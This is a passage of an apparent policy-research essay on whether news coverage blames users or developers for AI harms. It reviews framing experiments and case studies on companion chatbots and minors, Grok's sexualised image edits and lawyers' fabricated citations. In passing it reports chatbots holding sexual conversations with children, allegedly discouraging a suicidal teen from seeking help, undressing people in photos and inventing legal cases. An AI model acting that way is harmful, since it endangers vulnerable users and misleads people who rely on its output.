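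Advice is especially hard to judge by this standard. Saeri and colleagues also asked experts how vulnerable each group was, and the median ratings for users and affected people were 4 to 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. An editor who agrees with the experts could therefore publish tips for users because users are vulnerable, and still believe that developers should fix the problem. A content analysis that counts each tip as a claim about responsibility would wrongly record this as disagreement with the experts.

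A fairer test would compare coverage and ratings one risk at a time. Allaham and colleagues sorted news stories using the same MIT risk categories as the Delphi study, and Saeri and colleagues have published their data. Researchers could record whom those stories hold responsible for risks such as false information or overreliance on AI, then check whether the press assigns users more responsibility than experts do.

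Public opinion has another weakness as a standard for judging whether coverage is fair, because these surveys cannot show where people's opinions came from. A woman who holds an AI company responsible may have read about a lawsuit, had a bad experience with a chatbot, or always distrusted large companies. If she got her opinion from the news, her agreement with the news doesn't show that the coverage was fair.

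## Experiments on how coverage changes blame and support for regulation

Researchers can test whether news changes people's opinions by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a news story. They have done this with stories about poverty and road crashes, and others have run related experiments on climate policy and AI.

### The argument about limited attention

In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) object to treating AI use as a question of personal morality. Their examples include statistics on the energy cost of a single chatbot query, the shaming of academics who use AI, and companion apps that remind users they are not talking to a real person. They argue that attention in public policy debates is limited, so talk of personal responsibility often crowds out talk of collective action.

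They accept that users are sometimes responsible, and think courts rightly penalised lawyers who cited false AI-generated information. But they oppose companies and governments treating such cases as a reason to relax safety measures.

Their evidence comes mainly from research on climate debates. They also borrow an example from Matej Cíbik, who argues that campaigners against slavery achieved more by demanding its abolition than by demanding freedom for slaves, because the first demand directed attention to legislation rather than to individual owners. The example is suggestive, but no experiment can test whether the second demand would have achieved less.

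A newspaper article that focuses on users can weaken regulation in this way only if it leads readers to blame users, that blame leads them to prefer remedies that users carry out, such as checking a chatbot's answers, and that preference reduces their support for laws. Any of these steps can fail. A reader might blame a careless user and still conclude that the law should require safer chatbots because people are careless.

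### Poverty on the television news

Iyengar's research on television is the classic evidence that a story can shift blame. For *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, people from Suffolk County, New York, filled in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes. In *Framing responsibility for political issues*, Iyengar (1990) compared news that presented poverty as a general condition with news about one poor person. Viewers held society responsible after the general reports and the poor person responsible after the individual cases. He later described a similar effect for terrorism in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (1996), and argued that television's reliance on single cases makes it harder to hold officials accountable.

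Iyengar (1987), in *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs*, found that television news influenced how people explained national problems, and that these explanations were related to how they rated the president. The second finding is weaker evidence of cause and effect because a researcher can randomly assign which report people watch, but not what they conclude from it. Someone who already dislikes a president may prefer explanations that blame him.

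Springer and Harwood used messages about older people to test whether stories affect policy attitudes by changing whom readers hold responsible. They found that some episodic stories, which focus on an individual, did affect policy attitudes through how much responsibility readers assigned to individuals. This did not happen when the person in the story fitted a stereotype.

Applying Iyengar's results directly to chatbots is risky. Many people had firm views about whether the poor deserve help before they watched his videotapes, and a report about one poor person could easily bring those views to mind. There is no equally familiar stereotype of a person who believed a chatbot. Coverage of psychiatric harm was also full of individual cases, but it mostly blamed the product or its maker.

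### Three versions of a crash

An experiment on road crashes is more relevant to news coverage because it varied the text of an article and measured which remedies readers wanted. Tara Goddard, Kelcie Ralph and two colleagues gave people a news story about a car that hit a pedestrian and asked who was responsible. The table is based on Hannigan (2021), *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*.

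| Version | What the text did | How readers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Described the crash in the usual style of American news | Tended to blame the pedestrian |
| Driver-focused | Made the driver the focus of its sentences, wrote "crash" and not "accident", and avoided making the car the actor | Were much less likely to blame the pedestrian |
| Thematic | Added crash statistics and a description of the road | Shifted blame from the pedestrian to the road, and gave more support to lower speed limits and redesigned streets |

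BikePGH, a cycling and walking group, says in its tip sheet *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023) that the driver-focused text reduced blame for the victim by 30%. The tip sheet does not give the starting level of blame, so the reduction could be large or modest.

The driver-focused version moved blame from one private person to another, and Hannigan reports no change in the remedies its readers preferred. Support for changing roads rose after an article that gave readers a reason to think the road was part of the problem. If AI coverage works similarly, blaming "the chatbot" instead of users may do little to increase support for regulation unless reporters also explain what the developer did.

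The thematic version also gave readers new facts. A person who learns that a road encourages high speeds has good reason to blame the road, so the result is better evidence that adding context changes blame than that wording alone does. In *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims*, Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) similarly suggest that reporters include local crash figures and check whether there was a crosswalk nearby before mentioning that the pedestrian was outside one. A reporter covering a chatbot's error could similarly ask how often it makes such errors and whether the user had any practical way to notice.

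Goddard thinks crash reporting helps explain the lack of widespread public pressure for safer American roads, according to the Bloustein School's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020). The experiment makes that more plausible, but people who tell a researcher that speed limits should be lower may not press a city council to lower them.

### A cheap measure next to an expensive one

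The last step in the chain is the crowding-out hypothesis, which holds that individual remedies weaken support for laws. For years there was little evidence for it. In 2017, Richard Thaler, an economist known for his work on "nudges" (small changes in how choices are presented that leave people free to choose), complained in a blog post that the only reference given for one version of the worry was a newspaper opinion piece by George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein recall in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that the lack of evidence prompted them to run experiments, which they published in 2019.

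Participants in the first experiments imagined they were policymakers. Some could introduce a tax of $40 on each ton of carbon emissions or do nothing. Others could introduce the tax, a green energy nudge, both or neither. Under the nudge, electricity companies would automatically sign households up for renewable energy, and households could opt out. Participants offered the nudge could still choose the tax, so the extra option should not have reduced support for it.

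| Participants and policies | Support for the tax alone | Support for the tax with a nudge available |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people recruited online | 70% | 55% |
| 401 people, tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people, costs of the tax emphasised | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people, costs emphasised, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| 400 people, costs emphasised, retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |

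The drops in the second and third rows could each be due to chance. The comparison between the last two rows is more informative. A nudge about pensions did not change support for a carbon tax, so the effect does not seem to come from a general reluctance to introduce two policies at once. Across all the environmental experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37), which is fairly small by usual conventions but large enough to decide a vote.

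People with training in policy reacted in much the same way. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76% of those who considered the tax first supported it, compared with 59% of those who considered the nudge first. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein think that a cheap measure gives people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. Their last experiment fits this explanation: support for the tax fell from 70% to 60% when participants saw the nudge first, but it was 72% when they also learned how little the nudge would achieve. This information did not significantly reduce support for the nudge. A newspaper could likewise tell readers how many errors they will probably miss even if they follow its tips.

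The green energy default is a government nudge that works without any effort from the householder, whereas a reader has to act on a tip every time she uses a chatbot. An effortless nudge can make a tax look unnecessary, but a tedious tip might make the reader want the company to do the work instead. These experiments are good evidence that people trade off policies when they see them side by side, but weaker evidence about the effects of advice in newspapers.

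Chater and Loewenstein argue more broadly that behavioural scientists should consider how research on individual remedies affects the prospects of system-wide ones, and crowding-out is one of their reasons. In their later book, excerpted in *The Long Push To Blame Systemic Problems On Individuals*, they also accuse corporations of promoting personal solutions to problems such as litter. They could be right about the corporations even if crowding-out turns out to be weak, because a company may promote such solutions in the hope of avoiding regulation, whether or not they have that effect.

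### Reading about individual remedies

News readers usually come across one remedy and move on, rather than choosing from a list of policies. Two research teams have tested conditions closer to this, and their results conflict.

In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with 1,800 people on climate change, retirement savings and public health. Some participants learned about policies aimed at individual behaviour, such as awareness campaigns, and others about taxes and mandates. The first group proposed more individual measures. They were also more likely to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem, and to donate to an organisation that educates individuals rather than one seeking systemic reform. The researchers call this effect an "attentional opportunity cost", which is very close to Maitra and colleagues' idea.

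However, these results compare people who learned about individual measures with people who learned about systemic ones. The gap could arise because the first group lost interest in systemic reform, because the second group gained interest, or both. If only the second group changed, a newspaper that publishes tips misses a chance to build support for reform but does not reduce it.

*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi et al., 2025) found no such reduction in two experiments. In the first, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated the effectiveness of ten climate measures. Depending on the group, eight, five or two were individual and the rest systemic. In the second, about 620 members of the Australian public rated eight individual measures, rated eight systemic ones, or took a science quiz. Everyone then answered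 questions about climate policy, the need for systemic change, and how responsible governments and individuals were.

The mix of measures had no detectable effect on any of these answers. All three samples held governments more responsible than individuals. The quiz group provides a baseline because its members read about neither kind of remedy.

The first experiment was too small to rule out crowding-out. With about 100 people in each group, it would detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations between two groups only a little more than half the time. The second had about 200 people per group and would detect such a difference roughly 85% of the time, so its result is harder to dismiss. But it could easily have missed a real effect half that size.

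Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that the studies may disagree because Hagmann and colleagues asked participants to propose policies before judging who was responsible. Participants who had just read about awareness campaigns may have proposed more such campaigns, then given answers that matched their proposals. National differences could also explain the disagreement, since Americans may be more inclined to see individual and systemic remedies as competing.

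Other research is similarly mixed. According to the review by Ghasemi and colleagues, people in Japan became less supportive of a carbon tax after completing a checklist of ways they saved energy. In another study, remembering past environmental actions reduced support for such a tax, but the effect disappeared and even reversed when people reflected on how those actions fitted their values. This suggests that the wording around a tip could matter a lot. "Check the answer and you will be fine" might make readers stop worrying, while "check the answer, because nobody has fixed this yet" could have the opposite effect.

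### When the driver and the car both fail

The experiments on AI mostly concern blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. In the most relevant cases, a human and a machine shared control of the car and both made mistakes. The main driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian, and the backup driver failed to intervene. Participants rated each driver on 100-point scales, with either the car or the company that designed it representing the machine.

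| Study | Participants | How much higher the human's rating was |
|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | 786 recruited online | 17 points |
| Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 11 points |
| Realistic newspaper articles | 2,000, representative of the US population | 3 points |

People blamed the machine less when the other driver was human. In the first study, a machine acting as main driver got a blame rating of 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, although it had done the same thing in both cases. When only one driver made a mistake, people mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine.

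A person who fails to check a chatbot's answer is roughly like the backup driver. If the result also applies to chatbots, readers may blame a developer slightly less once they learn that the user could have caught the error, even if the reporter describes both failures fairly. This would be a milder form of the moral crumple zone, created by readers rather than the press.

Awad and colleagues worry that the public will put too little pressure on manufacturers and that juries will be too lenient with them, so they suggest that safety standards may have to come from government. They point out that before the 1960s American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to a car's occupants because people blamed crashes on drivers.

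The history is a fair warning, but the representative sample showed little sign that the public is lenient toward the machine side. Its members gave the machine side about 66 points of blame out of 100 and the human about 69. The study did not ask about regulation. The gap between human and machine was 3 points in this sample but 11 in another that read the same kind of article, which is a reason to be careful with the other experiments here, several of which relied on volunteers recruited online.

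### Dividing up the blame

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether giving an AI system a personality protects the company behind it from blame. In one experiment, 163 people read about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as putting high-status people first in line for COVID-19 vaccines. Half the descriptions gave the system human details, such as presenting the vaccine system as a tall 30-year-old man called Tay who liked hiking and had a dog. Participants who read these details blamed the AI more, but they did not blame the company any less.

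In another experiment, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. This time participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company, its AI management team and the government. When the story described the AI as "Tony", a fun-loving guitar player, they assigned more of the responsibility to it and less to the company.

The response format could explain much of the difference between these results. When people divided responsibility into shares, one party's share could grow only if another's shrank, as with shares of news coverage, whereas people who could rate each party separately did not blame the company less. The evidence from the second experiment is also weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and neither change would be statistically significant under the more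 usual two-tailed tests. Even in the humanlike condition, people assigned more of the responsibility to the company than to the AI.

This agrees fairly well with the "Dr. A.I." experiment, in which grammar hardly changed average ratings of the company. Agentic wording seems to lead people to place some blame on the machine, but the evidence that it reduces blame on the developer is weak and depends on how researchers ask the question.

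Joo's participants could not assign responsibility to users because users were not on the list. In *Blame attribution in human-AI and human-only systems*, Franklin, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2023) avoided lists by studying tweets about well-known cases, including the fatal Uber crash, the algorithm that predicted British students' exam grades, and some incidents that did not involve AI. Of 563 tweets that assigned responsibility, 32% named an algorithm, 14% the government, 13% a company, 8% developers and 6% users.

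People seldom named users unprompted, but some of these cases hardly had a user to blame, since students did not choose to have an algorithm predict their grades. Because the study was not an experiment, it also cannot show whether people got their views from the news. It does suggest that an experiment that lists "the user" as a possible answer may produce more blame for users than people would express unprompted.

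### One article and one questionnaire

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of a single exposure. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small when people saw competing frames, as news readers usually do. For example, someone may see tips for using ChatGPT and a headline about a lawsuit against OpenAI on the same day.

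Changes in opinion can also fade. In a survey of 2,688 Americans, Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, tested videos about a carbon tax and about public views on climate action. Support for the tax rose at first but faded over the following months. The effect of a single article about chatbots would probably last no longer than that of a video made to persuade people.

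Repetition could strengthen or weaken the effect of coverage. Iyengar was concerned about television's constant reliance on individual cases. A viewer might absorb from hundreds of reports what she would forget from one, or she might stop noticing. An experiment with one article can't show which happens.

Such an experiment also cannot test all of Maitra and colleagues' argument, which concerns what gets attention in public debate as well as what a single reader attends to. Participants read what the researcher gives them, but an editor with one reporter to spare may have to choose between a guide to safe chatbot use and a report on a bill. The guide could then replace the report without changing any reader's opinion of regulation. Ghasemi and colleagues cite research showing that media and public attention to climate change fell during the COVID-19 pandemic while concern about it remained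 stable. Different subjects evidently compete for limited attention, but that does not establish that safety tips displace policy news within the same subject.

Climate policy is also an imperfect guide to AI policy. A carbon tax raises people's own bills, which gives them a reason to welcome an easier alternative, whereas most people probably expect AI companies to pay for testing. This could make crowding-out weaker for AI. The nudge experiments partly support this idea. Telling participants that the revenue could reduce other taxes kept support for the carbon tax high, at 73%, but emphasising the tax's costs did not make crowding-out noticeably worse. Many Americans also don't trust their government to regulate AI, so they could blame a developer entirely and still not want a law.

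### An experiment on users and developers

None of these AI experiments gave some people a story about users' responsibility and others a story about developers' responsibility, then measured support for regulation. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Every participant could read the same article reporting that a chatbot gets three in ten questions about medicines wrong, with one of four endings:

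| | No demand on the developer | Demand on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **No advice** | A few sentences about the university that did the research | The company should fix the chatbot before promoting it for health questions |
| **Advice** | Readers should check the answers with a pharmacist | Both |

If advice crowds out regulation, people who read it should support regulation less than people who don't. The ending with neither remedy provides the baseline missing from the comparison reported in *Costly Distractions*. The ending with both would show editors whether they can publish tips without reducing support for regulation, as long as they also say what the developer should do.

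Participants should rate how responsible the user, the developer and the government each are for causing the problem, and for fixing it. They should then say whether they support a specific law with a stated drawback, such as compulsory testing that delays new chatbots by six months, because almost everyone agrees with "more regulation" in the abstract. The researchers could also offer to send a message to each participant's representative and count how many accept.

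The effect of advice could plausibly be as small as 0.1 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need about four times as many to find out whether the demand on the developer changes the effect of the advice by 0.1 standard deviations. A smaller group could receive a different article of the same type every week for two months and answer the questions again some weeks after the last article.

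## What happened to policy after heavy coverage

Experiments on readers can't show whether coverage leads to laws, because legislators can ignore a change in public opinion or act on a news story that most of the public never read. Finding out requires looking at what officials did, when they did it and what reasons they gave.

It is reasonable to credit the press with a policy change if the coverage came first, the officials who acted cited it, and other causes, such as lawsuits, lobbying or whistleblowers, would probably not have produced the same change alone. Timing by itself is weak evidence, because almost every subject that reaches a legislature has had some earlier coverage. Citations are better evidence, though an official who has already decided to act may look for articles to justify it. Other causes are the hardest to rule out, because reporters learn about many harms from lawsuits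 and whistleblowers, and the coverage often appears on the same day as the lawsuit or the whistleblower's disclosure.

### Coverage and Congress

Researchers call the influence of coverage on which problems the public and officials treat as important "agenda-setting." *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) points out that little of their work concerns AI. The political scientist Daniel Schiff came closest to measuring agenda-setting on AI in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024). For each week from 2017 to 2019, he counted public tweets with the hashtag #AI, tweets about AI by members of Congress, and *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He used keywords to find the messages about innovation, ethics or competition with other countries. He then estimated how much more one group wrote in weeks when another group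 was one standard deviation more active than usual.

| More messages from | Extra messages from | Extra per week | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | Congress, all AI | 0.87 | 13.1% | 0.024 |
| *New York Times* | Congress, innovation | 0.41 | 18.0% | 0.012 |
| *New York Times* | Congress, ethics | 0.27 | 13.6% | 0.079 |
| Public | Congress, all AI | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
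| Congress | *New York Times*, all AI | 1.57 | 8.5% | 0.010 |

The effect was smaller than the percentages suggest. In a week of unusually heavy coverage, members of Congress together sent less than one extra tweet about AI. The relationship also ran in both directions, and a single event, such as a hearing or a product launch, could have prompted both the articles and the tweets in the same week. In another model, which included all three groups and looked at the weeks that followed, Schiff found only a borderline influence of the newspaper on Congress, with a confidence interval that included zero.

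Schiff suggests that policymakers may listen to the public and the media only when the subject is innovation and the economy, which would make coverage of safety research less likely to lead to regulation. The figures don't really establish that pattern, though. The estimate for ethics was about as large as the estimate for AI in general, but it was not statistically significant, probably because Congress wrote only about two tweets a week on ethics. Tweeting also takes a politician little effort, so even a clear effect on tweets would not show an effect on laws.

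Other studies measure coverage but not policy. *The AI Regulation Agenda in Traditional Mass Media*, by Trein, Maggetti and colleagues, classified 8,608 articles from France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, published between January 2020 and July 2025. Articles about innovation and growth tended to favour self-regulation, while those about risks and ethics tended to favour stricter rules. Legislators may have ignored these recommendations. Bruinsma and colleagues sorted 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI by author and found 31 by academics and 14 by politicians. They conclude that academics lead the debate, but politicians can vote on policy without writing opinion pieces.

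A study of the European Parliament gives some reason to doubt that news coverage matters much. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (CAIS, 2026) reports Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer's finding that the Parliament's narratives about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, even though the release of ChatGPT set off an enormous wave of news in that period. However, the Parliament added requirements for the models behind such chatbots to its draft of the AI Act in 2023, so legislators can evidently change a law without changing their narratives about it.

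A randomised experiment would be feasible and more convincing than any of these. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes one in which researchers and a think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy, varying whether the email contained a story or expert information. A similar experiment could use two news articles about the same faulty chatbot, one full of tips for users and the other full of criticism of the developer. Until someone runs it, the best evidence on users and developers comes from following individual cases.

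### Chatbots and minors

In August 2025, Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them.

This is unusually clear evidence of press influence, because Meta removed the rules before the article appeared, and outsiders could hardly have demanded the removal of rules they didn't know existed. Whoever gave Reuters the document also deserves part of the credit. According to *FTC Demands Answers from AI ‘Companion’ Makers on Kids’ Safety* (Truță, 2025), Senator Josh Hawley then opened an investigation, and Meta made further changes.

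On 26 August, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The journalist Kashmir Hill was the first to report the complaint, in the *New York Times*, as 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* acknowledges. Her article and the lawsuit became public on the same day, so no later decision can be attributed to one rather than the other.

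Hill's article, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *A teen was suicidal. ChatGPT was the friend he confided in*, opens with Adam's friends, his love of basketball and his practical jokes. Officials focused instead on the companies' responsibility. In a letter that month, 44 state attorneys general cited reports of chatbots having sexual conversations with minors and warned AI companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it" (quoted in eWeek's *FTC Presses Meta, OpenAI, Others on Kids' AI Chatbot Exposure*).

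On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to supply information about their chatbots for a study, not a prosecution. It asked how they tested the chatbots' safety, limited the effects on children, and told users and parents about the risks. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) explains one commissioner's support for the inquiry and cites eight sources. Six are news articles, including those by Hill and Horwitz, and the other two are the Raines' complaint and a White House plan for AI. Meador wrote that chatbots are "products like any other" and that those who offer them must obey consumer protection law.

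Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, had already called for a study of chatbots designed for companionship, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). So the August coverage may have hastened an inquiry that would have happened anyway. But Holyoak's concern seems to have come partly from the press. In a statement quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *FTC probes AI ‘friendship’ chatbots for risks to kids*, she referred to "reports" of alarming conversations and of companies ignoring their own employees' warnings.

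In October, California's two senators asked the FTC to broaden its review. *Letter from Sens Schiff and Padilla to FTC Chairman Ferguson* (2025) asks for tested safeguards, reports of failures to independent bodies, and penalties for companies, as well as better tools for parents. Five of the letter's six sources are news articles. The link to one, from NPR, contains a tag that ChatGPT adds to links it supplies, so somebody in a senator's office probably found it by asking ChatGPT, perhaps after deciding what the letter would say. Counting citations can therefore exaggerate how much officials learned from the press.

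### From California to New York

The August coverage also cannot explain the origin of SB 243, California's first law on companion chatbots, because state senators introduced the bill in January 2025, seven months before the Raines sued. In October 2024, news outlets had covered an earlier teenager's death, but that coverage also accompanied a lawsuit. The later articles may have helped the bill pass. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and on the same day he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether. Any pressure the coverage put on him did not determine how strict the law would be.

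SB 243 requires companies to tell people they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise be misled, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors to take breaks.

In its reply to the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. It denied liability and cited violations of its terms of use, according to a headline collected in Feedbagel's *Teenager Confided Suicidal Thoughts to ChatGPT Before His Death*. This was a defence against a claim for damages, so it addressed what caused his death, not who should make chatbots safer. By then OpenAI had itself promised new safeguards, including controls that parents have to set, Ortutay (2025) reported in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*.

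Legislators placed requirements on chatbot companies and did not take up the argument about misuse. In 2026, state lawmakers introduced nearly 100 bills about chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). By September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that these laws mostly require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, protect minors, respond to users in crisis and stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

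California went further on 10 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, evidently named after Adam Raine. The law requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). It was one of several child-safety bills he signed, and the measures include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

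New York followed in late October with a law that ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) called farther-reaching. It bars developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human with children, encourage self-harm or have lewd conversations with them. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, counts 12 categories of banned features. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and nine of the twelve earlier state laws also start that year. So as of December 2026, it was too early to know whether most of these rules protect anyone.

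The early coverage and the laws largely match, since both made companies responsible for the remedy. The press also gave parents advice. In December 2025, Tuquero (2025) told the Raines' story for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and linked to a companion article of tips on talking to children about chatbots. Legislators still passed laws, but this is only slight evidence against crowding-out because nobody knows what they would have passed without such tips.

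### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could post a photograph of a woman and use Grok, the site's chatbot, to edit it so that she appeared undressed. Some did the same with pictures of children. Computer Weekly reported that the research group AI Forensics examined images from the last week of the year and found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", of whom 81% appeared to be women.

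X first responded by threatening its users. In early January, the company announced through its safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. Many articles carried the statement, including Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

Early descriptions of the case partly agreed with X about the cause. Computer Weekly referred to "misuse" of Grok, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* said people had "misused" the chatbot to make the images. The word is fair, because someone who uses a chatbot to undress a stranger in a photograph has done something wrong and knows it. As with Tay, though, the company had decided how the product would respond to requests from the public. Both sources then discussed what the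 British regulator would do about X, so they associated users with the cause and the company with the remedy.

The regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026, and its announcement cited "widespread reports" about Grok. Ofcom had not previously issued X or xAI a formal breach notice over AI-generated intimate images, according to its reply in *Freedom of Information request*. Within days of the announcement, X said that Grok would no longer undress real people in places where this was illegal. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) attributes the change to criticism from the British government and campaigners.

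The coverage came first and the regulator referred to it, but the press was probably not essential. The images were on a public website, where victims, campaigners and ministers could see them without a reporter's help. Meta's document, by contrast, was secret until Reuters obtained it.

### What Ofcom can ask of X

The Online Safety Act, the British law that Ofcom enforces, gives duties to the companies that run online services. They must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to stop people encountering it and remove it quickly. Ofcom says its role is to judge whether sites and apps have taken appropriate steps, so it can't simply order a developer to build a better chatbot. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

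The law firm Katten explains that an AI image shared on X counts as user-generated content under the Act. The law treats the user as the source of the image but makes X responsible for dealing with it. The Act does not cover a chatbot if people can only talk to the chatbot itself, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot produce pornography. Some of the companion chatbots that American states now regulate could presumably fall outside the Act in Britain.

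Despite X's promise in January, an investigation in June found explicit AI-generated images of famous women still on Grok's platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, which people had used to sexualise her. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether an AI company is liable for what its system produces. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies generally that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

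Despite the headlines in January, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open and contains no finding that X broke the law. During the investigation, Ofcom discovered that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proof of age. X corrected this fault, which Ofcom says was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to the duties that protect everyone from illegal content, setting aside those that specifically protect children. It planned another update before the end of the year.

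X tried to make users responsible, but British law made the company responsible. The company paid no fine in the nine months to October 2026. Users are also responsible under British law, because early in 2026 the government brought into force an offence of creating such an image of an adult without consent.

### Invented citations

Courts held the users responsible when lawyers began citing decisions that a chatbot had made up. The problem became famous through a passenger's claim against the airline Avianca in New York. In May 2023, the *New York Times* covered the case under the headline "Here's What Happens When Your Lawyer Uses ChatGPT", and in June the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

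The press cannot have prompted that decision, because before the article appeared, the airline's lawyers had failed to find the cases and the judge had demanded an explanation. The judge did not need a new law either. Under a long-standing federal rule, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that it rests on existing law after a reasonable inquiry. Courts and professional bodies have since explained what this means for lawyers who use AI, without placing any duty on the developer. Some judges ask lawyers to certify that they have checked anything a chatbot wrote, and in 2024 the American Bar Association advised that lawyers remain responsible for verifying it.

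Sanctions have become heavier in some cases:

- In New York, a federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI-generated citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 invented items in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar. The headline of Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* suggests that his attitude did not help.
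- In Ontario, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs to the profession's regulator in June 2026. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called it the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

In a Delaware case, the duty to check a brief extended even to a lawyer who had little time to do so. A judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, including the local counsel, who accepted responsibility although he had received the brief at the last minute. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two and spared the local counsel.

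Coverage may have indirectly made courts stricter with lawyers who cite fake cases. In 2023, a lawyer could plausibly say he had not known a chatbot could invent a case. After three years of articles about lawyers who were caught, that excuse is hard to believe. If judges reason this way, publicity has increased the user's responsibility, even though nobody set out to protect the developer.

A lawyer who wanted OpenAI to pay his fine would have to explain why he signed a document without reading the cases in it, which is probably why such claims have not become common. People who never used the chatbot have a better claim. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT invented a legal complaint that accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned users that answers could be wrong. The Munich court that ruled against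 Google over its AI overviews a year later took a different view of a developer's liability for false statements, but neither ruling relieved lawyers of the duty to check the cases they cite.

### Age, profession and an obvious company

The table sets the early coverage beside the law.

| | Chatbots and minors | Grok images | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early coverage: cause | Companies and their chatbots | Users who misused Grok | Lawyers |
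| Early coverage: remedy | Companies, later also parents | X and the regulator | Lawyers |
| Company's position | OpenAI: the user misused ChatGPT | X: users will face consequences | Users should check answers |
| Main legal duty | Companies | X as a platform; users for the offence | Lawyers |

In all three cases, the remedy in the coverage roughly matches the remedy in the law. This is weaker evidence of press influence than it looks, because reporters and officials may have reached the same conclusion from the same facts. The citations case is a reason to take that possibility seriously, because the match is closest there and the press had the least to do with the outcome.

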